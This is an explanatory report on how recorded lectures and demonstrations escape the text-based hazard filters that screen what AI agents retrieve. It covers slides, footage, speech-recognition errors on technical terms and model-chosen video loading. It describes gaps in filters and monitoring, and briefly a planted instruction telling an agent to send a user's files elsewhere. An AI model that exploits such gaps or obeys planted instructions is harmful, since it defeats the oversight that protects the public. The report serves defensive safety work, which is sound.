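# Recorded lectures and demonstrations as a gap in the hazard filters on AI retrieval

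## Why retrieved material is screened, and what a recording contains

A large language model answers using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that store what it has learned, and its context, the material it is processing as it writes a particular answer. In retrieval, an agent, meaning a model equipped with tools such as a search engine or a browser, runs a search, opens a page or a file, and copies what it finds into the context. Developers who want to stop a model from helping with, say, biological weapons can therefore try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights and can screen what the agent retrieves.

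Most such screens analyze text, but a lot of practical teaching is in recorded lectures and demonstrations, where someone talks, points at slides and does things with their hands. A text screen may receive only part of that, or none of it. This matters only if a model can use a retrieved source after the knowledge has been removed from its weights.

### What removal from the weights achieves

Weight-level removal means keeping knowledge out of a model's parameters, either by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has. Unlearning has the weaker record. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that many unlearning methods mask the targeted knowledge and leave it in place, and a little fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of documents) often brings it back. Filtering holds up better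 because the model was never trained on the documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering and trained a one-billion-parameter model against the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else, using medicine as a harmless test subject. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

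These results all concern someone who retrains the model, rather than someone who gives it a document. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even if unlearning worked perfectly, a model that can learn from its context could pick up the missing facts from such a document and would then behave as if it had never lost them. The paper concludes that developers need content filtering even with exact unlearning.

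In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both the removal and the way around it. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It trained each one on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, and the models differed only in which documents the team had taken out.

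The target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", facts closely related to biological weapons work but harmless enough to study openly. The team used a language model to compile a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from expert-labelled scientific papers. Its strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more of those terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a trained classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

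To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public four-way multiple-choice test of such proxy knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the team discarded the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also ran a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing would score 25% on either set.

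| | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Options not shown together | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| Average on general-knowledge tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

On the harder version, the filtered model scores at the level of guessing. On multiple choice it still scores ten points above guessing, so the removal is substantial but incomplete. It is also durable, since the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

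To test the effect of giving the information back, the team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the labelled set and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question for each that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the closed-book condition the models saw only the question, and the filtered model scored close to chance. In the open-book condition they also saw the abstract, and the filtered model came close to the unfiltered one. The accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, describes this condition as retrieval without noisy, misleading or contradictory material, and notes that a small difference remained.

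The exception was circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing when the unwanted subject comes up. Models with this defence failed the questions even when given the answer. But no model resisted fine-tuning and an open book together. That combination requires access to the weights, so it is mainly a risk for models that anyone can download.

The open-book test is deliberately easy. The model is given the right passage, which is short, and only has to read it and pick one of four answers. The result does not show that a filtered model could find the passage itself or use it to carry out a long procedure. Research on a harmless subject suggests that models' ability to use supplied information goes somewhat beyond reading comprehension. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) reports on three models that were made to unlearn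 20 classic computer algorithms. Without hints, there were 9 algorithms that none of the models recovered. With explicit hints in the prompt, versions of one small model reached success rates of 37.5% and 18.8% on two of the algorithms, compared with 0.8% and zero for the original model.

O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that if dangerous material is easy to search for, a person can search for it too, and the model adds little. This objection is stronger for a single web page than for a large set of long recordings, which an agent could work through faster than anyone could watch them. They also see a use for retrieval, since a developer could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model's weights and supply it from a database only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. That arrangement works only if untrusted users cannot get the same material from the open web through the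 same agent, so it also depends on a check at the point of retrieval.

### What retrieved pages do to an agent's answers

Unlike the *Deep Ignorance* models, which had no refusal training, the models behind working agents are usually trained to refuse some requests. A developer might hope that this training makes up for any harmful material that retrieval lets in. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how far it does so. The study compared eight open-weight models' answers to 320 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with and without a relevant page from a set of 1,405 real web pages. A separate model graded each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human raters.

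Retrieved pages raised the average grade from 1.80 to 2.66 and the share of answers graded 3 or higher from 28.7% to 47.1%. The increase depended on the pages being relevant. With pages on an unrelated subject, the average was 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 without any pages.

Unexpectedly, pages that argue against the harmful act, such as warnings and safety notices, also raised the average, to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues often could not find the harmful details of the resulting answers in the page. They attribute this to the page activating related knowledge already in the model's weights. If they are right, filtering sources cannot prevent all of the extra harm, because no filter should block a harmless document such as a fire warden's evacuation notice. This would also be a reason to keep removing hazardous knowledge from the weights, since a page would then have less to activate. Neither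 study tested a filtered model as a web agent, so we can only guess how the two safeguards combine.

Among closed commercial models, pages that oppose the request raised the grade by only 0.07 to 0.09 points on GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 on two Gemini models. The average increase for the open-weight models was 0.45. All of these models are now old. The effect seems to go in the same direction across models, but its size depends heavily on the model. The benchmark contains only English-language web pages, and Nawal and colleagues leave pages with images or video to later work.

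### The filter and its errors

A retrieval hazard filter checks the material an agent has fetched and blocks or flags anything dangerous before the model reads it. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the process into six stages: external sources, indexing, retrieval and ranking, context assembly, answer generation, and delivery. The hazard filter runs between retrieval and context assembly. On the open web, a search engine has already done the indexing, so the agent fetches material, the filter checks it, and then the context is assembled.

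Besides filtering sources, a developer can screen the user's request or the finished answer. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, a check on finished answers cut the share of harmful answers with retrieval to 5.1%, but its false-positive rate was between 21% and 25%. The source filter's particular purpose is to keep retrieval from supplying hazardous knowledge that the model lacks.

A filter's performance is measured by its recall, the share of hazardous items it catches, and its false positives, the harmless items it flags. Improving one usually worsens the other. On a test set that mixed scientific papers with ordinary web documents, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had a recall of 98.21%, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. That trade-off works well for training data, because removing nearly a tenth of the documents hardly affected the model's general scores. In retrieval, every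 false positive is a page that a student or a doctor asked for and did not get, so a developer will want a more selective filter and will probably have to accept lower recall.

The web study gives an indication of how much recall such a filter might lose. Nawal and colleagues ran the pages through Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model (a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe). It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful act. When it could see the harmful request next to the page, it stopped 86.1% of such pairs and none of 488 benign ones, though detection then depended more on the request than on the page. Llama-Guard-3-8B is a small, general-purpose classifier, and a filter built for one hazard should do better. Even so, the 39.4% result is a reason not to assume that text, the easy case, is already under control.

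A coverage gap is a class of sources that a filter does not examine, or examines with clearly lower recall. A filter can have high overall recall despite such a gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent could come across 1,000 hazardous items, 960 of them web pages and 40 of them recordings. A filter that catches 95% of the pages and none of the recordings has an overall recall of 91%, but it gives no protection when someone searches the recordings.

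Gaps can also arise unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues note that their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, and that a classifier trained on papers might struggle with the same knowledge in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. So they had a language model rewrite the papers in those formats and added the results to the training data. This was a sensible precaution, but a lecture transcript that a language model writes from a paper is tidy, complete and correctly spelled, with every quantity stated where it belongs. A real lecturer may hold up a spoon and say "about this much", which leaves the quantity out of the transcript.

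Retrieved material poses another danger that is easy to confuse with this one. An attacker can plant an instruction in a source, such as a hidden line telling the agent to send its user's files elsewhere, and the agent may follow it. Xu and colleagues survey 135 works on the security of retrieval and sort the attacks by what they damage: the correctness of the answers, the availability of the service, or the confidentiality of private data. An accurate, unaltered lecture meant to teach a dangerous subject damages none of these. A detector that looks for commands addressed to the model, or for text that does not fit its surroundings, will let the lecture through because it contains neither. A retrieval hazard filter has to judge what a source would teach, and a planted instruction need not teach anything dangerous. The difference matters particularly for sound, because most research on harmful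 audio concerns jailbreaks, which are audible inputs that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

### The five channels, and a pottery lecture

Most of what a web page teaches is in its words. A recording spreads it over five channels of information, and a screening method may examine some and skip others. A 50-minute pottery lecture, with about 6,000 spoken words, can serve as a harmless example. The lecturer teaches a glaze, and the glaze recipe stands in for the material a filter should catch.

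| Channel | What it carries | In the pottery lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Everything anyone says | The names of the ingredients |
| Other sound | Machines, timers, liquids, the noise of tools | Nothing of the recipe |
| On-screen text and figures | Slides, diagrams, labels, writing on a board | The quantities, on one slide |
| Visible action | Movements of hands and objects, their order and pace | The mixing technique |
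| Metadata | Title, description, tags, date, name of the uploader | Nothing of the recipe |

The quantities appear on a slide for 40 seconds, a little over 1% of the running time, and the lecturer never reads them aloud. The camera shows a pair of hands doing the mixing, with no description beyond a remark like "until it looks right".

A transcript, whether from the video's own caption track or from speech-recognition software, contains the 6,000 words and so only the ingredients. A filter might still catch the lecture, because flagging it takes much less information than following it. If the ingredients were rare enough, their names alone would be sufficient. But glaze ingredients such as clay and silica come up in many lectures that contain no recipe, and a filter that flagged them all would be useless.

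The model's input matters as much as the filter's. If the agent fetches only the transcript, the model and the filter get the same 6,000 words, and both lack the same quantities. But if the agent passes the video to a model that processes images and sound directly, while the filter still checks only the transcript, the model can receive the slide and the footage of the hands without the filter having examined either.

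## How agents find and open recordings

How an agent opens a recording determines whether the filter and the model receive the same material. The agent can fetch an existing transcript, transcribe the audio, or pass the video and audio directly to a model that accepts them. In Google's newest arrangement, the model chooses which parts of a video to load. A text filter can check a transcript, but it has no text to read when the model receives the video and audio directly.

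### Routes that turn the recording into text

The source that takes the least effort to use is the caption track, the timed transcript that a platform stores with a video. Teknium's *Youtube Content* describes what the software agent Hermes does when a user shares a YouTube link. The agent runs a small program in its terminal that returns the transcript with timestamps. If there is no transcript in the requested language, the agent accepts any available language, and if there is no transcript at all, it tells the user. It splits transcripts longer than about 50,000 characters into overlapping pieces and summarizes them one by one.

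When an agent fetches a transcript with a terminal command, only text enters its context, so a text filter can check all of it if the filter covers terminal output. A filter that the developer has attached only to the search tool and the browser would miss it. The filter also has to handle whatever language the transcript is in. When a long transcript is summarized in pieces, the filter has to check the original pieces, because a model has already read each one by the time its summary exists.

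When a video has no caption track, an agent can transcribe the sound with automatic speech recognition (ASR). The video-searching agent in *Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) relies on transcripts made with Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. The model that writes the final answer gets the transcript, cut off at 25,000 characters, and 128 still frames spaced evenly through the video.

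The developer makes the transcript here, so the filter can read all of it before it is cut. The 6,000 words of the pottery lecture come to more than 30,000 characters, and roughly the last fifth would reach the filter but not the model, which is safer than the reverse. But the filter depends on the software transcribing the words correctly, and it passes the 128 frames without checking them.

### Routes that pass on pictures and sound

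According to Google's documentation of September 2026, developers can give Gemini models a video by uploading a file or including the link to a public YouTube video in the request. By default, Google's software uses static frame sampling, extracting one frame per second and placing all the frames in the context in a single pass, together with the sound. Developers can change the rate or limit the request to a segment of the video. In its Google Cloud documentation, *Video understanding*, the company suggests a rate below one frame per second for videos with little movement, such as lectures.

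Models process images and sound as tokens, just as they do text. Google counts each video frame as 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 at the higher setting. With sound and timestamps, video takes about 100 or 300 tokens per second, so the 50-minute pottery lecture takes about 300,000 or 900,000. Its transcript would take 7,500 to 10,000, by Google Cloud's rule of thumb that 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 words. An agent that has to look through many recordings therefore has good reason to prefer transcripts, even when its model can handle video.

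A text filter cannot read the words on a slide in a video frame unless other software extracts them first. When the developer's program sends a YouTube link, Google's servers fetch the recording, so the only text the program handles is the question, the link and the answer. To check anything else, the developer has to obtain the video or its captions separately. An uploaded file is easier to check because the developer already has it. Static sampling also helps with screening because the developer knows in advance which frames the model will get and can run an image check on exactly those.

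Native audio input works in a similar way. Google encodes each second of sound as 32 tokens, or 96,000 for the pottery lecture. The model receives the lecturer's voice and whatever else the microphone picked up, although Google Cloud warns that its models may make mistakes with sounds other than speech. This process produces no transcript, so a developer who wants to use a text filter has to transcribe the recording separately. The filter then checks the speech-recognition software's transcript, which can differ from the audio the model receives.

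### When the model chooses what to load

Static sampling uses most of its tokens on frames irrelevant to the question. In September 2026, Google introduced an alternative "agentic" mode on four of its smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash Lite. In this mode, the model starts from the question and moves around the video's timeline, requesting pieces of transcript, frames or sound as it needs them and adjusting the frame rate and resolution. Google reports that the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves answer quality by about 7%. It is off by default, but Google recommends starting with it, especially for long videos.

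In Google's worked example, a user uploads a lecture and asks for its three main arguments. The model searches the transcript for the topics, loads frames to check the slides, and then answers. It could follow the same steps if a user asked how much of each ingredient to use in the pottery lecture. The transcript might contain a remark such as "the amounts are up here", and the model could then load the frames from that minute at a resolution high enough to read the slide.

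A filter that ran beforehand sampled the video before anyone had asked a question, so it could not focus on this minute, whereas the model draws a new sample to suit the question. If the filter checked one small frame per minute, it may have skipped the slide or captured it with figures too small to read, and in either case it let the video through. Even a filter that checked every second at low resolution could miss small print that the model later enlarges.

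A developer cannot easily fix this from outside. Custom frame rates and clipping work only in static mode, so the developer cannot use them to restrict the model to frames that the filter has examined. The response includes one step for each request the model made and another for each result, but in Google's example these steps contain identifiers and signatures, not the frames or the words. Google Cloud describes the steps that encode the video as "opaque". The steps also require no reply from the developer's program, so the program cannot refuse a particular load. If the developer has turned on summaries of the model's reasoning, a line like "Loading visual frames to verify slide content" may appear between the steps. Such a line hints at what the model looked at, but it doesn't give a filter enough information to check the slide.

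Conversations make the problem worse because Google keeps the video available between turns. A follow-up question could direct the model to a part of the recording that nobody had asked about when the check took place.

Google is in a better position because the loading happens on its own servers, where it could check each piece as the model requests it. Google Cloud states that its models refuse to answer questions about videos that violate its safety policies. A developer worried about one specific hazard would have to trust that those policies cover it.

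### Which current models take sound or video

Google states that all Gemini models can process video. Judging by their documentation, the other two large American developers do not offer this in their main models.

| Model | Text | Still images | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-audio (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
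| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification for its flagship model as of September 2026, marks audio and video as "Not supported". In August, OpenAI's *Models* listed text and images as the inputs for its entire latest range. OpenAI has a separate model for audio, which takes neither images nor video, according to its *gpt audio* page. At the end of October, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed text and image input for all current Claude models and had no entry for audio or video.

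The table predates several new models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, again with text and images as input. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, so the table describes the previous OpenAI flagship. Google added three Gemini 4 models in the same month.

An agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra or Claude therefore needs a transcript to use anything people say in a recording, so text filters can screen the speech before the model uses it. Although these models don't take video as input, a program can cut a video into still frames and submit them as images. GPT-6 Astra also supports "computer use", in which a model operates a computer by looking at its screen, so it could in principle pause a video on a slide and read it. For these agents, the unscreened material is mostly what the camera shows, but with Gemini it can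 also include the sound.

### A link that was not supposed to open

Agents often have a general tool for opening links, which a developer may assume handles only web pages. Firebase's *URL context*, part of Google's documentation for app developers, describes such a tool for Gemini models. The page lists YouTube videos, other video files and audio files as unsupported, and refers developers to the video and audio functions instead. If the developer also enables Google Search, the model can find links by itself and open them.

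One tester got a different result. *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted* records three attempts in March 2026 to open a YouTube link with the tool, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three returned the status "success" and delivered 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens.

It is unclear what the model read. In the same series of tests, failed links produced fewer than 200 tokens and an ordinary web page produced about 3,145, so the tool must have fetched more than an error message. At Google's rate for static video, 1,300 tokens would cover 13 seconds, so the model probably did not receive the video itself unless it was a very short clip. As text, 1,300 tokens is between 800 and 1,000 words, which could be the title, description and other writing on the video's page, the transcript of a short video, or the beginning of a longer transcript. Asking the model would not reliably show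 what it read, because in three runs it gave different estimates for the length of one unchanging web page: about 11,000, 17,500 and 15,200 characters.

The test used one link and a model that Google has since deprecated, so the result may no longer hold. Still, a developer who relied on the list of unsupported types and so left YouTube links out of the filter would have had a coverage gap without knowing it. Firebase says that each link goes through a content moderation check and that those that fail get the status "unsafe". It also says that the tool first looks for a stored copy of a page and fetches the live version only if there is none. A filter that downloads its own copy of the page may therefore check a different version from the one the model reads.

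### Finding a recording by its title and tags

Video search engines mostly match an agent's query against a video's metadata, which may reveal little of what the video contains. Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, Video-BrowseComp, to measure how much this limits agents.

The October 2026 version has 660 questions. Annotators watched a video, picked a detail that can only be seen in it, and wrote a question with a short, checkable answer. They then reworded the question so that a simple search would not lead to the video. Some questions still give a date or words from the title, others describe the video only indirectly, and the hardest require several videos. For 450 of the questions, the agent searches a fixed collection of 12,455 videos totaling 2,178 hours. The search index covers titles, descriptions, channel names and tags, but nothing said or shown in the videos. The other 210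 questions are for the live web.

Liang and colleagues first tested the search on its own. The table gives the share of questions for which the right video was among the first ten results.

| Search method | Question used as the query | Query by Qwen3-VL-8B | Query by GPT-5.4 | Query by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 7.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 29.9% |
| BGE-M3, which matches meaning | 23.2% | 19.2% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
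| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which also matches meaning | 48.5% | 37.5% | 52.4% | 49.6% |

The choice of search engine matters more than the wording of the query. Having a strong model rewrite the question quadruples the success rate of keyword matching, but only to 30%. The best of the three engines reaches 48.5% with the original question, searching the same titles and tags. With that engine, having the small Qwen model rewrite the question lowers the success rate.

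When given the right video and asked only for the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, GPT-5.4 76.0%, and the small Qwen model 61.6%. When the models had to find the video themselves by keyword search, their accuracy fell to 39.8%, 27.8% and 11.6%. So finding the video is a bigger obstacle for Gemini than understanding it.

Video-Browser, the team's own system, narrows the difference a little. It models new queries on saved examples of earlier ones that led to the right video. It then previews each search result as 18 small frames and chooses the most promising result. After at most three rounds of this, it examines the chosen videos in detail. It scored 45.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.3% with the small Qwen model, more than double that model's score alone.

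The previews also matter for screening. For each question, the system previewed about 19 candidate videos and examined only three in full. A filter that runs only when the agent opens a video for detailed viewing would miss the frames from all the others, even though a model has already taken them into its context. Eighteen frames are unlikely to teach anyone a procedure, but one of them may show a slide with the hazardous details.

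The team also removed one type of input at a time from the version with the small model. Accuracy fell from 27.3% to 19.8% without transcripts and to 9.8% without frames. The annotators had deliberately chosen questions that need the pictures, so this isn't evidence that pictures generally matter more than speech, but it does confirm that an agent limited to transcripts misses much of what a video shows.

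It is hard to say how these figures would carry over to an agent on the open web. Liang and colleagues used keyword matching in the main test to imitate a platform's search box, and a better search engine would make the task easier. But the test collection has only 12,455 videos, a tiny number compared with YouTube, and searching a larger collection would be harder. Results for the live questions exist only for older models, and range from 15.2% for GPT-5.1 with web search to 26.2% for Video-Browser with the same model. The two sets contain different questions, so the lower scores cannot be attributed to the live web alone.

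### Agents against expert searchers

Today's video platforms search by metadata, but agents do much better with an index of what the frames look like. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of cooperating agents on 81 tasks from the 2024 to 2026 editions of an annual contest in which experts search large video collections under time limits. The agents used PraK, the search system that won in 2026. PraK indexes frames by their appearance, so a searcher can describe a scene in words and get matching images whatever the video's title. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough for a single graphics processor, and the study compared them with the three best expert runs of each year.

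In one type of task, the searcher has to find the one scene that matches a written description. Each of three agent runs solved nine of the eleven tasks. On eight of the nine tasks that both agents and experts solved, at least one agent run was faster than the fastest expert. The agents also made far more wrong submissions, 59 to the experts' 10. When the task was to find as many scenes as possible on a topic, the agents equalled or beat the best expert run in eight of thirteen cases. They could inspect more than 300 scenes in a five-minute run.

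In 46% of the agents' successful runs on written descriptions, the right scene was outside the top 100 results of the first search, too far down to reach by browsing in the time available. The agents found it by rewording the query or switching to another search function.

The agents did far worse where all the videos look alike. Asked to find a scene shown in a clip, they came close to the human experts on a varied collection, fell well behind on underwater footage, and solved none of the tasks on recordings of keyhole surgery. In 146 of 154 failed runs on the underwater and surgery collections, the right scene never came up in the search results. This was partly because the agents worked from a written description of the clip, while the experts could watch it.

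Jäckl and colleagues call the comparison with humans "only indicative". The experts used different search systems, and the agents had the complete description of a clip from the start, because the clock did not include the time spent writing the description. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, a modest open model with a visual index can do much of an expert searcher's work.

### What the difficulty protects against

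Recordings are mostly out of an agent's reach only in a narrow set of cases, so an accuracy of 39.8% or 45.1% is not a general reason to delay a filter for them. An agent will often fail to find a particular recording whose title and description reveal nothing about the part that matters, such as a lecture filed under "Week 7". It will also struggle to pick out one scene from a large stock of near-identical footage. Demonstrations at a laboratory bench may well resemble the surgical recordings in this respect, though neither study tested any.

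The benchmark's annotators deliberately avoided the obvious search terms, but someone who wants to learn a technique can search for it by name, and uploaders who want viewers usually put the subject in the title. Any competent demonstration will also do. If ten recordings teach the same thing and an agent has an independent 30% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 97% of the time. The chances are not fully independent, because a badly worded query can miss all ten, but the agent is still much more likely to find something useful than to find one given video.

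The difficulty also disappears when the agent has the link, which can come from the user, a course page, a forum post or a playlist. Gemini needs only the link to load a video, so the relevant figure is then the 82.7% it scored when it had the right video. A determined user may well search for the video themselves and use the agent only to watch it.

This limited protection may not last. It depends partly on how platforms index their videos, which filter developers don't control, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's newest model. Uninformative titles also hinder filters that judge recordings by their metadata, because those filters have no more information than the search engine did.

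## How accurate transcripts are, and what their errors do to a text filter

Speech-recognition software now gets most words right, but it often makes more mistakes on specialist vocabulary, which is what many hazard filters look for.

### What the word error rate leaves out

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the speech recognizer replaced with other words, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Suppose the recognizer replaces 240 words of the 6,000-word pottery lecture, leaves out 40 and adds 20. Those 300 errors, divided by 6,000 words, give a WER of 5%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. Ranzenberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2026), in *The Spoken Wikipedia Presentation Corpus*, measured 126% for one recognizer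 on Dutch.

WER weights every word equally, so a misheard "the" counts as much as a misheard ingredient name. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 words are technical terms that the filter looks for, and the recognizer gets 24 of them wrong. Its error rate on those terms is 40%. The other 276 errors fall among the 5,940 ordinary words, a rate of 4.6%, and the overall WER is still 5%. A recognizer that got all 60 terms wrong and everything else right would have a WER of 1%.

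*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. Behling's tool therefore calculates a separate error rate for a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A filter developer could calculate the same rate for the terms on the filter's blocklist, which would be more informative than the overall WER.

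The effect on a filter also depends on how many listed terms the speaker uses. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged any document that contained at least two. If a lecturer mentions ten listed terms once each, and the recognizer gets each one wrong 40% of the time, the transcript will still contain at least two in 99.8% of cases. With only three terms, that falls to 65%. The filter is therefore more likely to miss a demonstration in which someone names only a few substances than a lecture full of jargon. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice, a poor microphone or an unfamiliar accent can spoil several terms at once, and a recognizer that doesn't know a word may get it wrong every time.

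### Accuracy on talks, technical terms and accents

Sinhamahapatra and Niehues (2025), in *Do Slides Help?*, tested speech recognizers on ten talks from a 2022 computational linguistics conference, split into two sets of about an hour each. They counted a word as technical if it never occurred in a large collection of TED talks. The second set contained 276 uses of such words, and OpenAI's Whisper got 126 of them wrong. In one example, a recognizer transcribed the language name Kinyarwanda as "Kenya Rwandan".

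*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that uses recent YouTube videos. Professional annotators transcribed about ten hours of English speech in each of twelve subjects, and a language model then marked the specialist terms in the transcripts.

| Recordings | Version of Whisper | Error rate, all words | Error rate, technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference talks, first set | large-v2 | 8.81% | 24.62% |
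| Conference talks, second set | large-v2 | 13.45% | 45.65% |
| YouTube, AI technology | large-v3 | 13.56% | 28.53% |
| YouTube, biotechnology | large-v3 | 6.29% | 16.34% |
| YouTube, medicine | large-v3 | 5.69% | 13.78% |
| YouTube, arts | large-v3 | 7.29% | 9.00% |
| YouTube, agriculture | large-v3 | 9.43% | 7.60% |
| YouTube, humanities | large-v3 | 7.66% | 6.11% |

In biotechnology and medicine, Whisper's error rate on specialist terms is about two and a half times its overall rate. The best of the systems that Tu and colleagues tested still got 14.33% of the biotechnology terms and 12.31% of the medical terms wrong, so Whisper is not especially weak here. In agriculture and the humanities, however, Whisper did better on the terms than on speech as a whole.

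The two studies define a technical term differently, so the 45.65% and 16.34% figures are not directly comparable. Conference speakers use many newly coined names that no recognizer could have learned. Most terms on a hazard blocklist have probably been in textbooks for years, so the biotechnology figure is likely the better guide. At that rate, about one term in six would be missing from the transcript.

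Other recent tests found the same weakness despite low average error rates. *Attend to what I say* (2026), a study of slide presentations, reports a WER of 2.97% for a version of Whisper but describes it as struggling with technical terms, names and accents. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (Schuster, Trögele and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 recognizers on simulated conversations between German doctors and patients. Some of the best had a WER below 3%, but others did far worse, particularly on medical terms and dialect. One recognizer had a WER of 3.79% on the synthetic corpus in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), but its output contained only 65.5% of the specialist terms.

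Accuracy also varies widely with accent. The lowest WER that Tu and colleagues measured was 7.04% for Indian English and 23.68% for Scottish English, though the recordings differ in other ways, so accent may not explain the whole gap. The range across languages is wider. For Egyptian Arabic, the lowest WER was 7.78% on an older test of people reading sentences aloud, but 37.12% on YouTube speech. For Moroccan Arabic on YouTube it was 51.34%, or about one error for every two words. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model that takes audio directly, did no better, at 51.99%. A filter's recall on English lectures is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on lectures in other languages.

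Tu and colleagues left out recordings that noise or overlapping voices had made largely unintelligible, so a demonstration next to a running machine could produce a worse transcript than any of these, though it might not look worse. In tests for *REMORA* (2026), a voice-operated memory assistant, the WER nearly doubled as background noise increased, but the share of words missing from the transcript stayed below 0.27%. The recognizer almost always wrote a wrong word instead of leaving a gap. The resulting text is fluent, so neither a filter nor a person reading it can easily tell that a term has been replaced.

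### What slide text adds

Lecturers often put difficult words on their slides, so a recognizer that also receives the slide is more likely to spell them correctly. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues tested this by training Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts sound and images, on TED talks for which another model had generated slides. They report a 34% reduction in WER from the original model, which includes the benefit of the extra training. Compared with the same training without slides, training with slides lowered the WER on the second set of talks from 13.99% to 12.23%, and the error rate on technical terms from 40.22% to 30.56%.

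That gain is useful but still leaves three terms in ten wrong, partly because the slides don't contain all the terms. When the researchers extracted the text from the second set's slides, they found only about half of the different technical words the speakers used. The gain is similar in size to earlier results. *OCR-Enhanced Multimodal ASR Can Read While Listening* (2026) recounts that adding slide words to Whisper cut the WER by 14.3% on an older collection of videos explaining research papers.

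Slides can also make a transcript much worse. *Attend to what I say* tried correcting finished transcripts from the slide text, which raised the WER from 2.97% to 8.32%. Ranzenberger and colleagues gave two general models the complete slide, as text or as an image, without any special training. Error rates went above 90%, largely because the models copied out the slide or added explanations instead of transcribing the speech.

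Slide text copied into a transcript is less of a problem for a filter than for someone who wants an accurate transcript, because the filter mainly needs the term to appear somewhere. A developer who has already extracted the slide text can avoid the problem by running the filter on it separately, which would also cover terms that the lecturer shows but never says.

### Text that nobody spoke

Recognizers sometimes write sentences that have no basis in the audio. In the best-known study of this, "Careless Whisper" (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from a research archive on the language disorder aphasia through Whisper. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts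 in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

Later studies tested recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. This matters for demonstrations, in which the person may work silently for minutes at a time. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set of clips, so the rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test. Newer recognizers also have this problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of files with nothing to transcribe, and FunASR did so for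 29.3%.

Researchers have reduced these rates. Aparin and colleagues lowered theirs to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's internal processing, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. The standard version of Whisper includes neither improvement.

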